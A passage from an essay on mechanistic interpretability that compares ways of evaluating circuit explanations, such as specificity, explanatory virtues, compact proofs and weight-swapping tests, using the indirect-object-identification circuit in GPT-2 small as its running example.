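If ablation lowers the logit difference by 3 on one paraphrase and by 1 on another, the variance is 1 and the average square is 5, so the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If the two effects are equal, the variance is 0 and the score is 1. Researchers could compute this score for the IOI heads using sentences from outside the 15 templates.

Some of the other measures can mislead if researchers report them alone. Specificity, which is part of causal validity, is the size of a circuit's effect on its own task divided by the total size of its effects on that task and a set of control tasks. If ablating a circuit has an effect of 3 on its own task and 3 on one control task, its specificity is 0.5. If the ablation instead has an effect of 0.5 on each of six control tasks, the specificity is still 0.5, even though the effect on the circuit's own task is now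 six times the effect on any control task. Readers would need to see the effect on each task to tell these two cases apart.

Barez and colleagues suggest measuring human interpretability by how much more accurately people predict the model's behaviour when they have the explanation. This would test understanding directly, but such studies are slow and expensive, and the results depend on how much participants already know.

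In their five-step protocol, researchers define the model, behaviour and success criteria; choose baselines; repeat the analysis with different seeds and settings; evaluate it on all five dimensions; and report failures along with favourable results. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies, that other metrics could be equally valid, and that any threshold for success is somewhat arbitrary.

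The protocol would probably improve papers more than it would improve summaries. Wang and colleagues had already defined their prompts, compared their circuit with a simpler one and reported where it failed, but Nanda's list omits all of this.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between explanations by their "explanatory virtues", which they take from the philosophy of science. They rate circuit-based explanations as good on accuracy and falsifiability, but poor on unification (explaining several phenomena together), fruitfulness, and appeal to general laws. Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation assigns to data nobody had when it was proposed. An explanation that holds only for the original templates would do badly on fruitfulness, so this virtue is a useful check on claims about general abilities.

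These virtues are harder to use when comparing two actual circuits. For example, an explanation is "hard to vary" if no small change improves its score for accuracy minus complexity. If the only data are the logit differences of the two intact IOI circuits, the one with 13 heads is both simpler and more accurate. But the backup heads are needed to explain what happens when researchers remove the name movers. The result therefore depends on what researchers want to explain, which they have to decide beforehand.

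Ayonrinde and Jaburi find a method called compact proofs the most promising. It turns an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy over a whole distribution of inputs is at least some value. A better explanation should give a higher guaranteed accuracy or a shorter proof. The method would make it much harder to present a partial explanation as a full one, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

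Haklay and colleagues suggest a way to check the classes of heads in a circuit without relying on anyone's description of them. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured this for pairs of heads and scored how well each published grouping fits, from −1 to 1. The classes in the IOI circuit scored 0.21, compared with an average of −0.28 for random groups, so they are better than chance but not sharply separated. The test also can't show whether "name mover" is the right name for a class.

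Readers of a summary are unlikely to see any of these scores, so it would help if authors stated the scope of a result in one sentence that others can copy. For IOI, that sentence could be "In GPT-2 small, 26 attention heads preserve 87 percent of the average logit difference between the two names, on sentences from 15 templates, when we replace the outputs of all other heads with their averages over matching sentences with three different names and leave the MLP layers intact."
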